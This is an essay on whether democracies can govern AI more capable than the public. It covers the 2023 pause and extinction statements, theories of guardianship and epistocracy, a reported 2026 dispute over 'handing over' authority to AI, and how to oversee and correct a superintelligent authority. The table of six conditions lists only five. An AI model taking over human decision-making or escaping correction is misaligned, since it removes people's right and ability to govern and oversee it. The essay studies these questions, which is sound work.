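# Public deliberation about advanced AI and democratic control of systems more capable than the public

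## The question and how it was asked in 2023

Democratic control of advanced AI, a subject in political theory and technology policy, concerns whether voters, and the legislatures and agencies that act for them, can govern AI systems that outperform the people who oversee them. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence means systems that far exceed people in nearly all of it.

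Few voters or legislators could design a nuclear reactor or run a drug trial, but legislatures regulate both by relying on specialists. The legislature sets the aims, and an agency hires engineers or pharmacologists who can judge whether a design or a trial's data are sound. Advanced AI systems may outperform the specialists too, so there may be no one who understands the systems' work well enough to judge it. A regulator who wants to know whether that work is safe might then have to rely on the company that built the system, or on another AI system.

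A capability asymmetry is a gap in ability between an agent and those who oversee it. The gap is bounded if the overseers can still judge the agent's work for themselves. Mathematicians, for example, can often follow a proof line by line even if they could never have found it. The gap is radical if the overseers can only trust the work or refuse it. Legislators face a bounded gap with reactors and medicines because they can hire people who are able to check them. A large part of the dispute is whether the gap with advanced AI is also bounded.

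### How the question became public

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Half a year later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), called it "a household name" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. Researchers had argued about the risks of very capable AI for years, mostly among themselves, and now politicians and newspapers joined the debate.

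The first big public intervention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories and pointed out that they wanted a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The number of signatories later passed 31,000, but no pause followed.

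The line about unelected leaders is a democratic objection, but the letter's remedy relies mostly on experts and includes no role for ordinary citizens. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators and liability rules.

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard Altman, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with Senator Richard Blumenthal playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Altman then proposed that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators. Marcus wanted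 a cabinet-level agency, and he wanted independent scientists to have access to AI systems before companies release them. Montgomery preferred regulating particular uses of AI over regulating the technology itself.

The senators had less confidence in Congress's ability to regulate AI than the witnesses did. Blumenthal recalled that Congress had failed to act in time on social media. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called it historic that large companies were pleading for regulation, but doubted that Congress could supply it: "I'm not sure that we respond quickly and with enough expertise." He added that the founders had meant the Senate to slow things down.

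Six days later Altman and two co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capability grows each year. They also proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit the largest projects. They called for "strong public oversight" and wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default settings of AI systems. They did not know how this would work, but promised experiments. They did not offer the public a vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence. They argued that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

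The shortest of these documents, a one-sentence statement released on 30 May by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, drew the most prominent signatories. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement deliberately proposed no policy. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to help people voice concern about severe risks and to "open up discussion".

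### Who was missing

Within days of the pause letter, four researchers on the harms of language models had asked who should take part in the discussion. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed that technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, since many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. They named the people who should have a say: immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers.

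The Senate hearing drew a similar complaint from theorists of democracy. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) observed that Altman and Marcus had both asked for a new agency and that neither had mentioned the public. The three writers proposed a global assembly of randomly selected citizens.

This is a little unfair to Altman, who said in his written testimony that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say" in how it develops. But he said so while defending OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step, so that people and institutions have time to adjust. In that account, the company decides what to build and when to release it, and the public has its say by reacting.

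In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) point out that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control," because whoever invites input has already set the agenda and chooses where input is welcome. They wanted the public to decide whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person) before anyone discussed guardrails for it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had already asked, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems at all.

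When the British government held an AI summit in autumn 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts signed an open letter to the prime minister. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they complained that the event had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI and focused too much on speculative risks.

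### The charge of distraction

Complaints about the focus on speculative risks were already common by then. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had asked readers in May to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to problems that experts had documented for years. Gebru and colleagues listed some of these problems: exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrating in a few firms.

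*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it. The editorial said this competition brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. The signatories had not done so, so presumably they thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, the paper argued, harms that were already happening deserved priority. It also argued that a reckless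 or malicious person using AI would become dangerous long before an AI system acting on its own.

I think it helps to split this reply in two.

Part of the question concerns priorities, and the answer to that part depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature*'s editorial that people can worry about two things at once, and that being wrong about one may do more harm than being wrong about the other. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a real heart attack is much worse than running unnecessary tests. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Connelly argued that, by this standard, *Nature*'s editors had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing the risk.

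They also compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. The shuttle programme had institutions with the authority to weigh the engineers' advice, even though they failed, but no such institutions existed for AI in 2023.

The rest of the reply is the causal claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in this claim. Hype and investment did rise alongside talk of extinction, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Even if the talk brought in money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

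Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes would be.

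The catastrophic headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

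So the distraction claim describes readers' thinking poorly, at least after they have seen a handful of headlines. But Nature's editors were mostly worried about who gets invited, what gets funded and which rules get written, which a survey experiment cannot measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulators' attention as still open.

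### Three questions in one

Much of the argument of 2023 is hard to follow because people confused three questions: who has the right to decide about advanced AI, who is able to decide well, and what makes governments act. The pause letter's signatories objected that technology leaders lacked the right to decide, then proposed a remedy that would supply competence instead. Durbin worried about speed and expertise in a single sentence, though a legislature can have one without the other. Lazar and Pascal feared that if AI systems became better than people at the tasks of governing, people would be tempted to hand them authority piece by piece, without ever deciding that ability confers a right to rule.

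Deliberation is meant to help people decide well. It is discussion in which people hear evidence and opposing arguments before they reach a judgement. Some of it happens in the public sphere, the places such as newspapers, town meetings and online forums where citizens discuss common affairs and form opinions that can influence government. It can also be organised through a mini-public, a group of people who are chosen by lottery (sortition), usually balanced to match the population, and deliberate on a public question. *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (Landemore, 2023) cites a count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of close to 600 such exercises by 2020.

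Good judgement may have little to do with what makes governments act. Durbin told the hearing that his committee had taken almost two decades to turn its attention to the abuse of children on social media. Political scientists explain such delays partly by salience, which is how much people care about an issue compared with others. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but a senator cannot tell from that figure whether anyone will vote on the issue.

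The salience of a problem can jump after a focusing event, which is a sudden, rare and visible event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to the problem at the same time. Such an event may open a policy window, a short period in which a change that was politically impossible can be adopted. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was referring to this sort of sequence when he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He wanted institutions in place before AI caused a similarly unexpected event.

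### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

OpenAI's founders were guessing when they wrote of systems beyond expert level within ten years. Marcus, at the Senate hearing, guessed at a longer wait, loosely suggesting 50 years for artificial general intelligence. In February 2024 Lazar and Pascal still judged existing systems far from it on every criterion except perhaps the use of language. By the end of 2026 AI systems match or beat skilled people at many tasks in fields such as mathematics and programming, so the gap in ability is no longer hypothetical for those tasks.

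## Does superior ability give a right to decide?

Plato wanted philosophers to govern the city after decades of training, because he thought they alone would know what was good for it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule guardianship, meaning government by a minority with a special claim to knowledge and virtue. He became interested in it because of nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that Americans had in effect left decisions about nuclear war to a small circle of officials and strategists, without choosing to give up democracy on the subject. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* cites the book for the principle behind this arrangement, that only a small minority of citizens is "sufficiently qualified" to decide.

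### Guardianship

In an essay drawn from the 1985 book, Dahl wrote that guardians would need moral knowledge to see what the public good is and instrumental knowledge to see how to reach it. They would also need virtue, in the old sense of being able and willing to pursue that good.

The case for rule by guardians is better than it may sound to a democrat. No country gives the vote to six-year-olds, so everyone already accepts that governing takes some competence. Passengers expect a pilot to have a licence. Governing a country is harder than flying an aeroplane, and its failures can kill more people, so it seems odd to demand much less of voters than of pilots. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) presents arguments like these at length, through a character called Aristos, before answering them.

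Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three claims in Dahl's defence of democracy: the people know as much about moral truth as any elite does, no elite would act on moral truth unless the people controlled that elite, and only the people can say who belongs to it. Shaveko rejects all three, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely right about the skills, but Dahl could accept it. A minority might govern better on average and still have interests of its own, and everyone else would still need a way to identify its members.

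Dahl also argued that technical knowledge does not settle which risks are worth taking. Suppose one defence policy would certainly cause a thousand deaths, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million. The expected number of deaths is the same. A weapons scientist may be able to supply both figures. But weapons science cannot settle whether a country should treat the two policies as equal or sacrifice a great deal to avoid the second, so the scientist has no better claim to decide that than any other citizen.

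None of this rules out relying on experts. A patient can follow a doctor's advice for years and still refuse an operation or find another doctor. Dahl saw a problem when people gave up the final say. They can do this unintentionally if a technology seems to need fast and secret decisions. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren has since examined the main ideas about what nuclear strategy requires and concluded that none makes nuclear weapons policy sufficiently compatible with democracy.

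Dahl was writing about human guardians. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that a superintelligent system might appear to have the knowledge Dahl thought no group could have. Rost asks whether the case against guardianship depends on human limitations or on something about government itself.

Superior ability seems to answer only some of the doubts about rule by experts. If an AI system really does know which policies work, the doubt about instrumental knowledge disappears. The doubt about virtue changes, because the system may have no family to enrich but may have aims that its developers never intended, and people would need to rule that out before putting it in charge. It would also be harder to tell whether the system is qualified. Voters can compare human experts by their records and by what rival experts think of them, but they would have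 to take on trust the qualifications of a system whose work nobody can judge.

An AI system might learn to predict what each citizen would choose after a year of careful thought about the two defence policies. It would then have the information that the weapons scientist lacked in the argument about risk. A democrat could still object that the people who will live with the risk have the right to make the choice, even if someone else can predict it. Because this objection is about rights, no improvement in the system's knowledge would answer it.

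### Competence and the vote

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan appeals to rights to argue for epistocracy, which means giving more political power to people who know more. He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the evidence or failing to understand it. Most people would say that the defendant had a right to a competent jury. An electorate also imposes its decisions by force on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan says those people have a similar right to competent decisions made in good faith.

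He considers several ways to arrange this, including requiring an exam for the vote, giving extra votes to people who pass one, and letting a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws. In the proposal closest to machine rule, everyone votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge, while officials record each voter's age, income, sex and so on. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if everybody had scored full marks, and the government follows that estimate.

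Brennan judges political systems mainly by their results, much as one judges a hammer. If an AI system governed more competently than any electorate, and in good faith, it is hard to see why his principle would apply only to human voters. Rost calls a superintelligent ruler the logical extreme of the argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher David Estlund: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In 2006 he debated the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought voters were so wrong about economics that economists should have more power. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, published in Cato Unbound that year, Estlund granted that some people know better than others what the law should be, but he saw a missing step between "I'm right about what the law should be" and "Therefore I should rule."

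Caplan objected that a majority bosses people too. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that "because I know best" seemed a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us." In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. His test is whether all reasonable citizens could accept the claim to authority, leaving aside people with crazy or vicious views. Claims of expertise usually fail this test, because a reasonable person can doubt that economists know best, or suspect that the sort of people who become economists share some bias. Caplan thought this came close to a circular defense of democracy, since so much depends on who counts as reasonable.

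*Against Democracy* offers another reply to Estlund. It claims only that incompetent voters have no right to rule others, not that experts deserve to rule. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* similarly argues that reasonable citizens could not reject a procedure that takes power from the ignorant but gives no extra power to experts. This reply seems too easy to me, because someone must still decide what counts as ignorance and write the exam, and reasonable people will disagree about that too.

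*Estlund on Epistocracy* also finds that Estlund fails to block every version of epistocracy, but offers a different reason for resisting it. The options open to a government may depend on how it makes decisions. If people cooperate more willingly with laws they helped make, an electorate that chooses poorly from a good set of options might still do better than experts who choose perfectly from a worse set.

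A sufficiently capable AI system might remove some of the usual doubts about expertise, but it could still fail Estlund's test. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that politics often concerns questions so complex that nobody has robust enough expertise to ground authority. A superintelligent system might be the first exception. *Authority and Expertise* argues that even where expertise is not in doubt, no single expert has authority over everyone in a society with many outlooks, because different citizens may have reason to trust different experts. Citizens could likewise have reason to trust different AI systems, built by competing companies in different countries.

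Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, went on to ask how large a gap in competence would have to be to override the claim to democracy. He says democracy makes people's power over one another symmetrical rather than removing it, so that nobody has legal power over someone who lacks the same power in return. He supposes that people have a right against asymmetrical power, and compares it with the right against paternalism, meaning interference for a person's own good or to stop them making a moral mistake.

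The right against paternalism has an exception when someone falls below some threshold of competence and interference prevents a serious error. Parents may therefore stop a small child from running into the road. Being better at a decision is not enough to justify interference. A financial adviser may not seize a competent client's savings just because she would invest them more wisely. Children also have no vote, so the right to an equal say must have an exception too. Defenders of democracy therefore need to explain why the threshold belongs at ordinary adulthood and no higher. Estlund thinks they may be able to, but they cannot avoid the question by saying that democracy is a matter of principle. He adds that a claim to vote is weaker than a claim to run one's own life, since a vote is power over others.

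On this account, people do not lose their right to govern when something more intelligent comes along, because adults who were competent enough before still are. But competence is relative to a task. A ten-year-old can choose lunch but not a mortgage. If AI makes the world faster and harder to follow, adults could fall below the threshold without becoming less intelligent. This seems to me a better argument for machine rule than superior ability alone.

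But an AI ruler's relationship to the public would also be more unequal than anything Brennan proposes. Estlund distinguishes having extra power over the laws from being less subject to them. An economist with two votes has only the first advantage, because he can still go to prison for breaking the laws he voted for. A colonial official might have both, and so would an AI system that made laws for humans, since few of those laws could apply to it.

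Defenders of machine rule might turn to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of authority Rost describes as a narrower path. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning if they can check its record. The argument is good when people can still check that record, as they can with a weather forecast, but it fails when they can no longer tell a good outcome from a bad one. Other ways of holding an authority to account also fail in that case.

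### Lippmann and Dewey on the public

Brennan's argument relies on evidence that voters know little about politics, a point the journalist Walter Lippmann had also emphasized. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that citizens respond to pictures in their heads, assembled from stereotypes and scraps of news, because the real world is too large and distant for them to know directly. He proposed bureaus of experts who would gather facts for officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he went further and called the citizen with a sound opinion on every public question a false ideal, because nobody, including political scientists, has the time. He thought that when the people in charge of some affair disagreed, the public could still notice whether one side was refusing to follow settled rules or submit to inquiry, and support the other side.

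The philosopher John Dewey admired the diagnosis but drew a different lesson from it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he accepted that modern society had outgrown its citizens' understanding. But he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He argued that experts cut off from the people they serve lose this knowledge and become a class with interests of their own. He thought the remedy was better inquiry, published in a form people could use, and better conditions for debate.

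Lippmann and Dewey disagreed mainly about how much the public could improve. Later writers cast them as technocrat and democrat, which is unfair to Lippmann. He wanted experts to advise rather than rule, and he distrusted insiders as well as the public.

Dewey said that most citizens need not be able to carry out investigations themselves, as long as they can judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns. His optimism depends on the gap in ability being limited in this way. If citizens could not tell what an AI system's findings meant for them, even after the best available explanation, better debate would not help much.

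Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches is harder to answer. However capable an AI system is, it has to learn from people what is wrong in their lives. It might do this extremely well, by asking everyone or by watching what they do, but the public would then be giving input to a process that somebody else controls, which Lazar and Pascal refused to call democracy. The wearer can also take the shoe off, and Lippmann's public kept a similar power, since it could turn against whoever was in charge.

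### Can many ordinary judges outdo a few experts?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave democrats a more ambitious answer in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose there are $n$ voters, an odd number so that they cannot tie. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

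$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum adds the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

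If each of the 101 voters is instead right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes it even less likely to be right.

Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a large enough crowd can outperform any fallible expert. The 101 voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, would together outperform an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. About 170 such voters would outperform an AI system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

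Real voters are unlikely to meet the conditions. They read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters follow one source, and otherwise they judge independently. If the source is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy drops from 98 per cent to 79. Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that errors about economics run in the same direction, for example against foreign trade. If so, $p$ may be below one half on just the questions where it matters. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* concludes that real democracies will do no better than a coin flip at picking correct policies. That is hard to establish, since it requires an independent list of correct policies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect anything better unless voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

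Advanced AI makes both conditions harder to meet. If nobody understands a question, every voter is guessing, and a majority of a million voters is no more likely to be right than a single voter. If everyone asks the same AI system for advice, each voter may become far more accurate, but they will all share its errors. In the extreme case, where everyone follows the advice, the majority is only as reliable as the system.

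The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who later joined the call for a global assembly, made a different argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She relied on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), who simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest value on a large ring of random numbers. Each solver had a rule for where to look next, such as 2, 7 and then 11 places ahead, and stopped when it found nothing higher. Solvers worked in teams, each starting where the last had stopped. Teams picked at random did slightly better than teams of the individually best solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random team usually had a member who could find a higher value.

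Landemore applied this to politics. Nobody can know in advance which perspective a future problem will need, so a group should include as many as possible, and the simplest ways to do that are to include everyone or choose members by lot.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that a diverse group never gets stuck for good. She also argued that their simulation's result came from randomness in the rules, not from diversity as people ordinarily understand it. The simulation used a ring of purely random numbers, so a solver who did well on one problem had no particular advantage on the next, and there was no real expertise to beat. When Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) made the ring smoother, so that nearby places had similar values, ability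 carried over between problems and teams of the best solvers often won.

The solvers in the simulation also all agree that a higher number is an improvement, but citizens often disagree about whether a political change is one, and talking does not always settle it.

Rost doubts that Landemore's argument extends to superintelligence, because the benefits of diversity appear among minds of broadly the same kind. In Hong and Page's model, diversity helps when somebody in the group can make progress from the point where the best solver is stuck. People might do that for an AI system if it had a blind spot they did not share, but otherwise they would contribute nothing to the search. A developer could also get diversity without involving people by running many copies of a system with different methods.

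Both arguments give reasons to keep people involved for as long as people notice things that AI systems miss. But it is risky to base the right to decide on these arguments, because anyone who defends democracy only because it finds better answers is committed to giving it up when something else finds better ones.

### The dispute of November 2026

In 2026 people inside AI companies began to argue about this in public, often under the name "handover", which means letting AI take control of humanity's future. On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to run companies and governments. He said people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable" without agreeing that it was good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will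 Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said he despised this consensus. He argued that its adherents had already been too hasty, since anyone who held the view five or ten years earlier would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. Ball published the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, as his own view and not necessarily the company's.

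Some people think a handover would be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. Estlund's question of whose satisfaction would count also applies. If only the developers had to be satisfied, everyone else would be ruled by a system that a few people had found acceptable.

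The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans made worse decisions. An old company slide, disclosed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

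Anthropic's rivals had already taken the opposite position without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

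Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will and that he did not want society to trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. This is close to Estlund's view that being right does not give anyone authority over others.

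Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Amodei had a mixed view of AI autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy would save many lives, but that limits might be needed where it threatened jobs or where AI was building the next generation of AI.

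In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and some AI leaders had told Mills privately that talk of turning over decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two chief executives both opposed it.

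The remark about life-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction between tasks and government fairly well, but his 2024 essay fits it less well. In the essay, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

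The line might also move bit by bit, as Lazar and Pascal feared. People might let AI carry out tasks, then choose which tasks to pursue, and then set their priorities for them. Each step might look like Dahl's patient taking a doctor's advice, but eventually people might no longer be able to refuse it.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that it matched Amodei's public record and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and thought other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had also disowned the silent consensus. Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that disowning a handover leaves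 open what to do instead. He knew of no alternative that was both stable and better, apart from not building superintelligence.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that the public should first decide whether to build such systems, and that Amodei had made that decision for everyone else. Lazar and Pascal had raised a similar objection in 2024. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, had proposed in September that a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI. When CBS asked Amodei that month whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was open to oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments, but said this "would be the work of years". Lovely pointed out that Amodei had also written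 that powerful AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

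## How institutions oversee agents that know more than they do

Altman and Amodei both say that people should keep control over their future. To keep it, people would need institutions that can control an agent more capable than they are. Governments have some experience with milder versions of this problem, such as overseeing generals and judges.

In what economists and political scientists call the principal–agent problem, a principal has to oversee an agent who knows more about the task than she does. For example, a homeowner hires an electrician to rewire her house because he has a skill she lacks, but without that skill she cannot tell how good he is or whether he cut corners behind the plaster. She can monitor him by asking for a certificate or paying another electrician to check the work. If the work is bad, she can refuse to pay, sue him or warn the neighbours. The prospect of these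 sanctions gives him a reason to work properly while she is out.

Sanctions are only as good as the monitoring behind them. Suppose the electrician gains $g$ by leaving out a safety device, someone discovers this with probability $p$, and discovery costs him $S$. Cheating loses him money on average only if

$$pS>g$$

If he saves 1,000 dollars by the omission and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a penalty above 2,000 dollars is enough to deter him. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 100,000 dollars. If nobody could ever discover the omission, no penalty would deter him.

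Legislatures rarely do all the monitoring of agencies themselves. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for affected citizens and groups to complain. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time and effort. But this approach works only if someone outside the agency can tell that something is wrong.

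### Central banks

Independent central banks show how these tools work together. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy now and leave the inflation for later, so many countries let an independent bank set interest rates.

In Britain the government gives the Bank of England a narrow mandate, an inflation target of 2 per cent, and the bank decides how to meet it. A separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see the result. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Committees of Parliament question the governor and the other officials who set interest rates. These officials serve fixed terms, and the government can replace them when their terms end.

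Rost uses central banks to illustrate a standard division of accountability into three parts: transparency, answering for decisions, and facing consequences for them. These checks are independent in the sense that even if a bank explains its reasoning badly, its leaders still have to face a committee, and politicians can still replace them.

The inflation rate is an imperfect measure of a central bank's performance, because an oil shock can push prices up however good the bank's decisions were, and a change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect. Legislators therefore rely on their staff and outside economists to help them distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. These advisers know roughly as much about monetary policy as the people at the bank, which limits the gap in ability between the bank and those who oversee it.

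### Six conditions for an AI authority

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what would happen to such checks if nobody could close the gap in knowledge between overseers and agents. He imagines a superintelligent system with a constitutional role in one narrow area, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must periodically decide whether to renew it. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on it pursuing its own aims.

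He evaluates this arrangement on six dimensions, treating each as a necessary condition, and applies each one first to an existing institution. The table lists the question behind each dimension, the institution, and his verdict on the imagined system.

| Dimension | Question | Existing institution | Verdict on the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its right to decide? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure; needs new theory |
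| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Review of EU laws by national parliaments | Structural failure; design may fix it |
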